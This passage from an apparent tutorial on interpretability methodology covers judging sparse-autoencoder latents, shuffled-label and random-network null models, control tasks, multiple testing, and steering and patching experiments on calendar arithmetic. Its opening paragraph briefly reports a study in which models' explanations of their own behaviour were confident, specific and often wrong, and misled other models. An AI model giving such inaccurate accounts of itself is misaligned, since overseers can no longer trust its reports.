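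Language models are open to the same influence. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), models were trained to explain their own behaviour, and other models used the explanations to predict it. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were confident, specific and often wrong. A detailed label for a latent carries the same risk, so a matching task should compare people who receive the latent's own label with people who receive no label and people who receive another latent's label. If all three groups do equally well, people can find the answer from the texts alone. If people do worse with the wrong label than with no label, they are following labels without checking them against the texts.

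### A minimal protocol

Suppose an analyst claims that most latents in a dictionary are interpretable. The analyst first writes down the pass mark and draws 100 latents at random, counting the inactive ones separately. Three judges who did not build the SAE then look for the intruder in each of 20 different sets of five excerpts per latent, without seeing labels. The excerpts should come from the whole activation range, and some intruders should closely resemble the other four excerpts. At half a minute per set, this takes each judge about 17 hours. If the claim is about the dictionary's average, those hours are better spent on more latents with fewer sets each, since Colin and colleagues found that the stability of such an average depends more on the number of features than on the number of repetitions.

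The analyst also hides 20 sham latents among the real ones, each with excerpts and marks chosen at random rather than by activation. Hoyle and colleagues did something similar with 16 deliberately bad topics. With 20 sets per sham, each judge gives 400 answers, enough to measure the real guessing rate to within about 4 percentage points. If that rate is higher than assumed, say 26%, the pass mark has to go up.

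New judges then test the labels by matching, using several pairs of similar texts for each latent and the two comparison groups described above. The analyst reports each judge's scores, kappa for the pass-or-fail decisions, and the latents on which the judges disagreed.

Readers will remember the examples in the figures better than the numbers. If one judge answers 20 sets for each of 100 meaningless latents, there is a 63% chance that the judge gets at least 9 right on at least one latent, and that latent's excerpts would probably look convincing in print. The analyst should therefore choose the illustrated latents at random too, and include at least one that failed.

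## Comparing the result with shuffled values, random networks and random directions

The sham latents measure how often judges find a pattern where there is none. An analyst can check the other steps similarly, by removing the structure that a claim depends on and repeating the analysis. Such a comparison is called a null model. A claim can pass one null model and fail another, because each removes a different structure. Shuffling the release years breaks their link to the songs. Giving the language model random weights removes what it learned in training but leaves the text unchanged. Giving an SAE random directions removes what the SAE learned about the trained model but leaves the model unchanged.

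### Shuffled values

Suppose a probe predicts the release years of a few hundred songs with a held-out R² of 0.06, and the analyst wonders whether this is luck. The analyst deals the same years out to the songs at random, fits and scores the probe again, and does this 99 times. If b of the B shuffled runs score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

p = (1 + b)/(B + 1).

If 3 of the 99 runs reach 0.06, then p = 4/100 = 0.04. The added 1s count the real assignment of years as one of the 100. If the years were unrelated to the activations, the real assignment would be equally likely to take any rank, so it would land in the top four 4% of the time. Without the added 1s, p would be 0 whenever all the shuffled runs scored lower than the real one, which no finite number of shuffles can justify. With B shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so getting below 0.05 takes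 at least 20 shuffles.

Each shuffled run must repeat the whole analysis, including the Manifold Probe's search for functions. If the analyst tried 32 layers and kept the best, each shuffled run must do the same. Works by one artist tend to have similar activations and similar dates, so the analyst should swap years between artists, keeping each artist's years together. Shuffling the years of individual works would make the shuffled scores vary too little and the p-value too small.

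A low p-value shows only that the activations and the years are related somehow. The model that has a direction for disco and none for dates still yields a probe that easily beats the shuffled runs, because shuffling breaks the link between disco and the 1970s. A stricter test shuffles years only among works of the same genre and medium. Disco songs then swap years only with each other, and a probe that detects only disco does about as well on the shuffled years as on the real ones. This works only for genres that the analyst has recorded.

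With a large dataset, the ordinary shuffle is an easy test to pass. Modell's five time features would pass it, since shuffled years would give an R² of about zero or less on thousands of held-out works. The interesting doubts about those features concern genre, artist and medium, which this shuffle doesn't test.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Random values can also reveal how much a probe is able to memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For each word in the vocabulary they drew one of 45 tags at random and gave it to every occurrence of that word, so that "walk" might always count as an adverb. Grammar is no help with this control task. A probe has to recognise each word and remember its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

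selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real tags, but it was also much better at learning random tags. Its small lead is therefore weak evidence that ELMo stores parts of speech nonlinearly. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0), possibly because single words are easier to recognise in the first.

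Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one by giving each distinct word in its corpus a random part of speech. But selectivity is hard to interpret, because the control score depends on the activations as well as on the probe. Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe itself can learn a control task, but when *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran one on a model with random weights, accuracy fell substantially. Low selectivity may therefore mean only that the model keeps words easy to tell apart. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike language, because "walk" can be a noun or a verb in real text. The best solution to the control task is to memorise the tag of every word and guess the most common tag for new ones.

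For songs, the natural control task gives each artist one random year. A probe can't score well on this task if the analyst splits the data by artist, as Gurnee and Tegmark did, so the score depends more on the split than on the probe.

### Many tests and a dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain that significantly predicted the emotional situations, because it tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests.

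*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a test on BERT, a Google language model, after its weights were replaced with random numbers. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through this network, averaged the activations over each sentence, and checked whether each principal component in each layer correlated with the review being positive. Some components correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than guessing, even though the randomized network had never been trained.

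Testing many components can produce correlations by chance. An analyst who tests 20 components at each of 13 stages of a network runs 260 tests, and about 13 will pass at the 5% level even if no component is related to the concept. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/260, or about 0.0002. A permutation test needs at least 5,199 shuffles to reach a p-value that low. An alternative that takes less computation is to record only the best of the 260 scores in each shuffled run and compare the best real score with those. This accounts for the number of tests and needs no more shuffles than a single test does.

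If someone searches a dictionary of 73,728 latents for one that matches a concept, about 74 would pass a test at the 0.1% level by chance.

### Networks with random weights

The probe still succeeds on a random BERT after correcting for the number of tests, because its success isn't due to chance. A random BERT gives each word a consistent vector, so the average over a review depends on which words it contains, and "awful" is more common in bad reviews. The vectors therefore contain real information about sentiment that didn't come from training. To test a claim about training, the analyst needs to run the same probe on random networks and measure how much better it does on the trained one.

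The appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares a trained BERT with 100 random networks per task, using the same formula as for shuffled values. In a sentiment test on 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. At the usual 5% level, this means that at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as each trained layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks. The other layers also contain the information, but much of it is already in the vectors for single words and remains after passing through random layers.

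A third test used Gurnee and Tegmark's places around the world with the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. The researchers kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. A ridge probe predicted the places' coordinates with an R² of about 0.45 from the embeddings alone and about 0.38 from the output of the last random layer. Probes on the trained layers scored slightly higher than probes on the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was about 25 standard deviations of the random scores.

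That figure makes the gain sound larger than it is. Random networks differ little from one another on this task, so a small improvement can be many standard deviations. The random layers also lost some of what the embeddings held, so a trained model could beat them by losing less. A claim that the layers build a map should therefore be measured against the embeddings' score of 0.45. Gurnee and Tegmark reported 0.88 for the much larger Llama 2-7b. The embeddings may account for a different share of that score, but checking takes little compute, and the map can't be credited to the layers without it.

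### Label scores for random networks

If random networks keep information about words, an SAE trained on them should find latents that someone can label. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each:

| Version | What they changed |
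|---|---|
| Trained | nothing |
| Randomised throughout | every weight matrix became noise with its original mean and variance |
| Randomised except embeddings | as above, but the vectors for input and output tokens stayed as trained |
| Before training | the weights that the model started from |
| Noise control | the trained model received a new random vector for every token |

In the noise control, the word "disco" has a different vector each time it appears, so there is nothing consistent to find. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream at several layers of each version and sampled 100 latents per SAE. Llama 3.1 70B labeled the latents and scored the labels by fuzzing. The score was the probability that a correctly marked text ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

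The noise control scored close to 0.5, while the other four versions scored similarly to one another. In the largest model, the curves for the trained and randomised networks overlapped. In the smallest, the randomised networks scored lower, which agrees with earlier work at Anthropic on a one-layer model. Detection scores and several measures of reconstruction followed much the same pattern. A good average label score therefore doesn't show that the SAE has found anything the model learned.

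The latents themselves did differ. One latent from layer 20 of a randomised network was active on the token "Stark" in Starkville, in the name of a lighting firm and in Tony Stark. Its label, about people or entities with authority, missed this. To measure how far latents depend on single tokens, Heap and colleagues took the texts that activated each latent most and computed the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

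where pᵢ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token i. The "Stark" latent has an entropy of 0 on those three texts. A latent that divided its activation equally between "disco", "funk", "soul" and "dance" would have an entropy of log 4, or about 1.4.

In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the randomised models, it tended to stay low. The noise control had the highest entropy of all, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of meaning and has to be considered together with how well the latents fit their labels. In the largest model, latents in the randomised networks tended to score worse as their entropy rose, and only the trained version had latents that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their labels. Those latents are much better evidence of learned concepts than the average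 score is.

### Random directions in a trained model

Comparing SAE latents with random directions tests whether the SAE's training found something better than an arbitrary way of dividing up the activations. In one of the first applications of SAEs to language models, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) scored labels for 150 SAE latents, 150 random directions and the components from two standard statistical methods. The latents scored clearly higher in the early layers of the residual stream. By layer 4 they were level with one of the statistical methods, independent component analysis, and in the last layer they had almost no advantage.

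Those random directions were not fitted to the model at all. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a more demanding comparison, in which one part of the SAE stays random and the rest trains as usual. An SAE has an encoder, which computes how active each latent is, and a decoder, which holds the directions used to rebuild the activation. One baseline fixes the directions at random. Another trains them but keeps each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A third fixes the encoder's weights at random values, so chance determines which texts activate each latent most strongly.

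The abstract reports that these baselines match trained SAEs, with 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 for label scores, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. Sparse probing picks the one latent that best separates texts with and without a concept, such as positive reviews, and measures how accurately it classifies new texts. Causal editing swaps latents between two inputs, for instance to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying its people speak French. The editing score averages how well the change succeeds and how well the other facts are preserved.

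These figures use the best baseline for each measure. The table shows the baselines separately for one type of SAE, BatchTopK, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

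No single baseline matches the trained SAE in every comparison. The probing result is the more worrying for SAEs. The trained SAE scored 0.22 above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and fixed random directions scored 0.19 above it, although Korznikov and colleagues had drawn those directions to match the spread of real activations. With 73,728 latents to choose from, at least one is likely to line up with a concept by chance.

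In causal editing, an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 because it would preserve all the other facts. Relative to that baseline, fixed random directions kept only about a quarter of the trained SAE's gain. The score of 0.73 comes from the SAE whose directions could move. In the two other layers tested, one of them in Llama 3 8B, even the trained SAEs scored only between 0.51 and 0.53, so a tie in those layers is uninformative.

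The word "match" is also imprecise here. Korznikov and colleagues ran 30 comparisons for each measure, with three seeds each. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for sparse probing and 20 for causal editing. Three seeds can easily miss a real difference, so the remaining comparisons don't show that the baselines are equal to the trained SAE. But the baselines come uncomfortably close on measures that researchers use as evidence of success, which is enough for the paper's argument.

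### A test with known features

Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations. Each had 100 dimensions and was the sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200 random ones. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct number of active latents, then measured how closely its directions matched the true ones.

When all the features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, counting a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a match. The fourth type, TopK, which fixes the number of active latents for each activation, recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, some features were active on 6% of the examples and others on only a few in a million. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK,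 JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7–9% of the features, while TopK recovered 43%.

Most of the features that the SAEs missed were rare. With the frequencies in this test, the most common 8% of features produce about 55% of all feature activity, so an SAE can explain much of the variance without finding the rest. This makes explained variance a poor guide to how many features an SAE has recovered. TopK's success shows that SAEs can do better, but its advantage didn't carry over to Gemma, where baselines with random parts came close to the trained TopK SAE too. The artificial features were also independent of one another, whereas real concepts, such as disco and the 1970s, can be correlated.

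### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four problems with explanations that need different remedies. More data or a correction for multiple tests can reduce estimation error, such as when a feature of time appears in one random half of the songs but not the other. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when an analyst fits a straight line to hours on a clock face. Non-identifiability means that incompatible explanations fit equally well, which was the difficulty with choosing axes. The fourth problem is a mismatch between the measurement and the claim, as when an analyst measures how well a probe reads the year and then writes that the model computes the year. This is a mistake even if the measurement is perfect.

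The random BERT case has both estimation error, in its uncorrected correlations, and a mismatch, in its probe. Random networks help with mismatches because they show what result the measurement gives when the claim is false. They don't help with non-identifiability, because two sets of axes for Modell's time features would beat a random network by the same margin.

The paper turns this into a reporting routine. For the time features, an analyst would state which works and which layer the claim covers, what kinds of function the probe could fit, and how error is measured. They would then report the error that remains after the best fit, whether other feature sets fit equally well, and how much the result varies across seeds, datasets and choices of analysis. They would also compare the result with suitable null models. Finally, they would state whether the claim is descriptive, predictive,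 causal or about the mechanism, and which rival explanations remain.

Suggested null models include shuffled labels, random weights in some or all of the layers, partly trained versions of the model, and random rotations of the activations. The right choice depends on the claim. For example, a ridge probe's penalty treats all directions alike, so its R² is exactly the same after a rotation. A rotation can test whether particular neurons matter more than arbitrary axes, but not whether Llama 2 represents dates.

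Several of these controls take at most one extra pass through the model, so saving compute is a weak reason to leave them out. The paper exempts studies of what people understand and exploratory work, which looks for hypotheses rather than testing them. The exemption for exploratory work seems right for the first figure in a project, but it doesn't cover claims in an abstract, which are no longer exploratory.

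### Replies to the random baselines

Defenders of SAEs have a good answer to the result for random networks: these networks are not empty. Suppose an activation is a sum of feature directions, x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where each z is the amount of one feature. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + …

The amounts stay the same even though the directions change, so an SAE can recover the same features. Heap and colleagues give a version of this argument. Their toy experiments suggest that small random networks with nonlinear units also preserve such structure. These networks may also add some, since their outputs looked sparse when the inputs were plain noise. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains their results for Pythia.

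A forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, suggests another reason for the similar scores, which is that latents that respond to one token are the easiest to label and random networks have plenty of them. The examples that Heap and colleagues print support this, since all nine latents from randomised networks activate on a single token in their strongest texts. The discussion also quotes Anthropic's 2023 test of a one-layer model with random weights, which found latents for words such as "file" and "nature", but Anthropic's researchers could make little sense of the others. On this account, the label on a random network's latent may describe the text correctly, but it is a mistake to credit the model with having learned what the label describes.

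The result for nearly random directions supports its conclusion less strongly. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a direction kept within a cosine of 0.8 of its random start has practically no chance of coming that close to a given true feature. But a cosine of 0.8 still allows the direction to move 37 degrees. If r is the starting direction and v is a meaningful direction at right angles to it, training can reach 0.8r + 0.6v, which has a cosine of 0.6 with v. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. These latents can therefore learn much more than "near-random" suggests. In addition, the encoder trains without this limit, and it determines which texts activate a latent, which is what a label score measures.

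This reply is weaker under tighter limits. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, sparse probing still scored 0.64 and causal editing 0.68, though a latent could still reach a cosine of 0.31 with a meaningful direction. Fixing the encoder tests label scores more cleanly. With the encoder fixed, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, so some interpretable latents arise by chance, but far from all of them.

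Both groups limit their conclusions to the measures. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones, and Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of evaluation, not a verdict on SAEs. If a trained and a random dictionary both score 0.9, the score is not evidence for or against the claim that the trained one contains learned concepts. A more sensitive measure may separate them, as entropy did for Pythia. Still, the burden of proof is on whoever claims to have found concepts. Korznikov and colleagues suggest training all three baselines alongside any new SAE, on the same data and with several seeds, and reporting the gap for each measure separately.

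The table pairs common claims with controls. If a control scores as well as the real analysis, the evidence does not support the claim, though the claim may still be true.

| Claim | Control | The evidence fails if |
|---|---|---|
| The activations carry information about release years | shuffle years between artists and repeat the whole analysis | shuffled years score as well |
| That information goes beyond genre and medium | shuffle years within each genre and medium | shuffled years score as well |
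| The probe does more than memorise words | give every word a random value | random values are as easy to learn |
| One layer, component or latent stands out | keep the best score from each shuffled run | the best shuffled scores are as high |
| Training produced the structure | randomise all the weights | random networks score as well |
| The layers add to the word embeddings | probe the embeddings alone, then with random layers on top | either scores as well |
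| Particular neurons have a special role | rotate the activations at random | arbitrary axes score as well |
| An SAE found better directions than chance | fix its directions or its encoder at random | the restricted SAE scores as well |
| A dictionary has latents for concepts as well as for words | compare label scores and token entropy with a random network's | the random network has as many latents that are high on both |
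| The model uses the structure | change the structure inside the model, and make random changes of the same size | the output changes no more than it does for random changes |

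## Testing whether the model uses the structure

A probe can outperform probes trained on shuffled values or random networks and still read information that the model doesn't use in its answers. An activation carries information for many possible continuations of a text, so much of it is irrelevant to any one of them. To find out whether the model uses a concept, an analyst has to change how the concept is represented inside the model and check whether the output changes.

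### Steering and interchange on three numbers

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a network small enough to check by hand. It turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x) and then outputs

0 × first number + 2 × second number + 1 × third number = x.

An input of 5 gives the activation (5, 0, 5) and the output 5. A probe can read the input from the first number with an R² of 1, but that number has a weight of zero, so it never affects the output. Only the third number carries the input to the output.

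In steering, the analyst adds a chosen vector to the activation. Adding (4, 0, 0) gives (9, 0, 5), and the output is still 5. Adding (0, 0, 4) gives (5, 0, 9), and the output rises to 9.

An interchange intervention, or activation patch, takes the new value from a second run of the network. An input of 9 gives (9, 0, 9). Copying the third number into the first run gives (5, 0, 9) and an output of 9, as if the input had been 9 all along. To patch along any direction v of length 1, the analyst replaces the original activation h with

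h + (v·h′ − v·h) v,

where h′ is the activation from the second run. Everything at right angles to v stays as it was.

Steering is the looser test because it can push an activation to values it never normally takes. The second number in this network is 0 for every input, yet adding (0, 2, 0) to (5, 0, 5) also raises the output to 9. Steering can therefore change the output through a number that the network doesn't use.

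### Steering release years

Modell steered Llama 2-7b along the fitted curve for time. He prompted the model about the release dates of 1,400 works, 200 from each decade, taken from the half of the data kept for testing. At the last token of the title, the intervention replaced the activation x with x + αφ(z), where φ(z) is the point on the curve for the target year z and α is 100. Modell fitted a separate three-dimensional curve at each of the 32 layers and tried 70 target years between 1950 and 2020, for a total of 2,240 interventions per work. He measured success by the probability that the model answered with a year within two years of the target.

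Steering worked best at layer 8 or layer 14, depending on the decade in which the work came out. The effect dropped sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20. It also varied a good deal with the target year. Except when the target was in the 1950s, the model remained about as likely as before to answer with a year at all, so the interventions mostly didn't damage its ability to answer.

In the later layers, probes can still read the year at the end of the title about as well as at layer 16, but by layer 20 the year no longer influences the answer, probably because later tokens have already copied the needed information. The first number in the small network was also readable without influencing the answer.

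The strength of the steering is a reason for caution. The probe's estimate of the average shift in the activation associated with year z is φ(z), so α = 100 adds a hundred times that shift. Modell compares steered runs with unsteered ones, which shows how often the model would name a year near the target without steering, but not what an equally large shift in another direction would do. A shift this large might, for example, disrupt the model so much that it falls back on a few common years, which would count as a success whenever the target was one of them.

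An analyst could measure how much of the success at each target is due to the time curve by keeping the fitted features but replacing their three directions with random ones of the same lengths. The random curve would probably do much worse, since the model's answers in Modell's experiment tend to follow the target as it moves through the decades, and a random push would land on the right year only by chance.

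Successful steering would not rule out the problem with disco. If the fitted curve near 1975 includes some of the model's direction for disco, adding it may make the model treat a song as disco and therefore guess a date in the 1970s. A simple check would be to ask the steered model for the song's genre instead of its date.

### Finding circles without concept values

Modell began with known years, whereas Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for shapes that nobody had specified. They reasoned that an SAE needs many latents to cover a circle, and that these will have similar directions. So they grouped latents by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the principal components of the result.

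Researchers divided about 25,000 latents from layer 7 of GPT-2 into 1,000 groups and inspected roughly half of the groups. Three of them arranged the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century in separate rings. In Mistral 7B, a larger open model, the researchers inspected about 2,000 groups and found the weekdays and months again. The word "winter" fell between December and January.

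A ring in two dimensions might only be two separate features plotted against each other. Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of the axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active at the same time. Latitude and longitude may be independent enough to count as two features. Directions for dog breeds also split into separate features, because a word usually names only one breed and so the directions are rarely active at the same time.

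The definition can exclude a shape that looks like a circle. Four equally common seasons, spaced evenly around a circle, form a square. After a 45-degree rotation, they split into two independent yes-or-no values, like the four decades in the Varimax example. Seven weekdays around a circle can't be split this way, because at every rotation, knowing one coordinate narrows down the other.

Real activations never meet such a definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues scored how close each group came. They measured how much knowing one coordinate helps predict the other, after rotating the axes to make this as small as possible, and how many of the points fit into a narrow band. Of the 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the weekdays ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. The scores narrowed the search, but the researchers chose these three groups because they recognised weekdays, months and years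 in them. They say they may have failed to interpret other groups with high scores.

### Moving a weekday around its circle

To see whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote 49 questions about weekdays, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 similar ones about months. Mistral 7B got 31 of the weekday questions and 125 of the month questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 has the circles too but got only 8 and 10, about as many as guessing would, so a model can have the circles without being able to do this arithmetic.

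For the two larger models, the researchers fitted a linear probe that reads the cosine and sine of the day's angle on the circle from the first five principal components of the activation at the day's token. They then moved the activation to the point for another day and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts. If the model uses the circle, moving the activation from Monday's point to Thursday's should make it answer "Two days from Monday" with Saturday instead of Wednesday.

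In the early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. It usually worked better than replacing the five components alone, perhaps because the rest of the activation still contained information about the original day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt. When the researchers moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

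The plane from the latents also worked, even though nobody had fitted it to these questions. Engels and colleagues measured success by subtracting the new answer's logit (the model's score for a token before it calculates probabilities) from the original answer's, so a negative number means the new answer scored higher. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average difference was −2.01 with the plane from the latents and −2.58 with the plane fitted to the questions. When they applied the layer 8 probes to layer 6, the fitted plane had no effect (0.03), while the plane from the latents still gave −2.32.

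They also tested whether the circle represents time continuously. They gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and plotted the layer 30 activations in the plane of the weekday circle. The early versions lay closer to the previous day and the late ones closer to the next. They had intervened on the activations for the calendar questions but didn't do so here, so the plot doesn't show that the positions between days affect any answer.

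Engels and colleagues conclude that the circles are "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks. The interventions don't fully support this, because they changed the day where the model first reads it, which would affect any later procedure that uses the day. The model might get the answer by rotating two steps around the circle, or it might use the circle only to identify the day and compute the answer another way.

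### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, examined how Llama-3.1-8B calculates with months. This model also arranges the months in a circle. But to find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 in ordinary base 10, gets 14, and converts 14 to February.

The model's mistakes already suggest that it doesn't find the answer by rotating around a circle of months. With intervals of up to 24 months, it answered every question correctly when the month's number plus the interval was at most 12, but only 55% when the sum was higher. The step from December to January is like any other step on a circle, so a model that used rotation should not fail more often after passing December.

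Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find where the sum takes place. This method learns a small set of directions for which interchange interventions change the answer as a hypothesis predicts. For the starting month, they patched from "six months after October" into "two months after April" and looked for directions that would change the answer from June to December. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of test pairs for which the model gives the predicted answer.

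The last token of the prompt receives the interval around layer 15 and then the starting month. Interventions just before the MLP in layer 18 could change the month with 93.4% accuracy and the interval with 97.5%. Just after the MLP, accuracy for the starting month was about 80 points lower, but interventions could now change the answer as a whole with 85.2% accuracy. The MLP had apparently combined the month and the interval. Weekdays, hours and plain sums followed a similar pattern.

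If the model had found the answer by rotating around the circle of months, a circle for the answer should appear when the model combines the inputs. Circular probes found the starting month's circle at that month's token throughout the layers. At the last token, they didn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined the inputs.

Patching between different tasks gives more direct evidence. Feucht and colleagues took the answer directions from "6+8=" and patched them into questions about months. At layer 18, the model converted the sum to the right month, here February, about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly. When they instead patched "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model tended to output 14, or sometimes 114. It gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers with extra hundreds,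 such as 114, and the patch never made a month more likely.

Patching also gave different sums for questions with the same answer. When the answer was March, the patched sum was 3 or 15, depending on the question. A circle of months has only one point for March, so it can't represent this difference. Even when the model had answered a month question wrongly, the patched sum was correct 63% of the time, which suggests that many of the model's errors happen when it converts a number to a month.

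### The same 28 neurons

The model does the addition with circles that represent numbers rather than months. On a circle with period 10, 4 and 14 share a point, and on one with period 2, all even numbers do. Feucht and colleagues fitted probes for such circles on plain sums, then used them to steer answers about months, weekdays and hours. Steering worked on average, but they had to multiply the circles' normal radius by 10, and it had little effect on some prompts, such as "Three months after January".

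They also looked for neurons in the layer 18 MLP that write mainly into the answer directions for plain sums, and 28 passed their threshold, about 0.2% of the total. These included nearly all the neurons that passed the same threshold for months, weekdays or hours. The table gives the model's accuracy with this MLP intact, with only the 28 neurons active, and with only those neurons switched off. The calendar questions cover one full cycle.

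| Task | Intact (%) | Only the 28 (%) | Without the 28 (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 | 14.3 |
| Months | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 | 8.3 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 | 4.2 |
| Plain sums | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 | 0.5 |

Switching off more than 99% of the MLP's neurons lowered accuracy much less than switching off these 28. The larger drop therefore probably didn't come merely from disturbing the layer. But accuracy without the 28 was still well above guessing, so other parts of the model must also contribute.

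The neurons form groups that follow the same periods as the circles. Two of them track whether the sum is odd or even. When the researchers switched off only these two, probability shifted to the neighbouring months, as expected if the model still represented the sum's approximate size but no longer its parity.

The account fits weekdays less well. When Feucht and colleagues patched weekday questions into sums, the results were consistently four too high, as if Monday were day 5 instead of day 1. For steering, counting Saturday as 0 gave the most consistent results, which would make Monday day 2. They chose both numberings after seeing the results, and they say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. The neuron experiment doesn't depend on a numbering, so it is the better evidence here.

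### What remains of the weekday and month circles

Most of what Engels and colleagues found still holds after Feucht and colleagues' work. The circles exist, they lie in two dimensions, and moving a day around its circle changes the model's answer. The rest of the model therefore uses the circle to identify which day or month the question mentions.

Evidence indicates that Llama-3.1-8B does the addition in base 10, using circles whose periods are unrelated to the calendar, rather than computing on the month circle. The label "months of the year" correctly describes what the month circle represents, but it would be wrong to infer from the circle's shape, as a person might, that the model counts around it like a dial.

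The correction may not apply to all of Engels and colleagues' results, which came from interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Feucht and colleagues warn that their mechanism may not carry over to models other than Llama-3.1-8B. They also studied only forward intervals, so the model might handle a question such as "four months before July" differently. They don't explain how the model turns 14 into February, though the circle of answers that appears after layer 22 could have a role in that step.

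### When a patch opens an unused route

An interchange intervention can itself mislead, even though it uses only values that the model has produced. In the network with three numbers, take the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the number that has no effect with the number that is always 0. Patching along v from an input of 9 into an input of 5 gives

(5, 0, 5) + (2, 2, 0) = (7, 2, 5),

and the output is 2 × 2 + 5 = 9. This looks like a perfect result, but the patch has left the third number, which normally carries the input, at 5. The first number differs between the two runs, and because v ties it to the second, the patch turns that difference into a change in a number that the network never used.

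Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2. Given a sentence that mentions Mary and John, followed by "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had traced how GPT-2 passes along the position of the repeated name, and had found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8. Yet Makelov and colleagues found a direction in that MLP that, when patched, reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47%. Patching the entire MLP instead increased the preference by 8%.

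If patching one direction has a much larger effect than patching the whole component, that is a warning sign. Makelov and colleagues ran a firmer test by removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output. A direction the model uses should work about as well without that part, but the effect fell from 47% to 14%. For a direction in the residual stream at the same layer, the effect went from 141% to 128%. An effect over 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average. They think the residual stream is less prone to the problem. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on its output.

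Which route counts as genuine can depend on the axes used to describe the network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the axes of their small network could make v the working direction and leave the other two with no net effect. They argue that a real model allows less freedom, because such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's activity with the residual stream. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who work on alignment search, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

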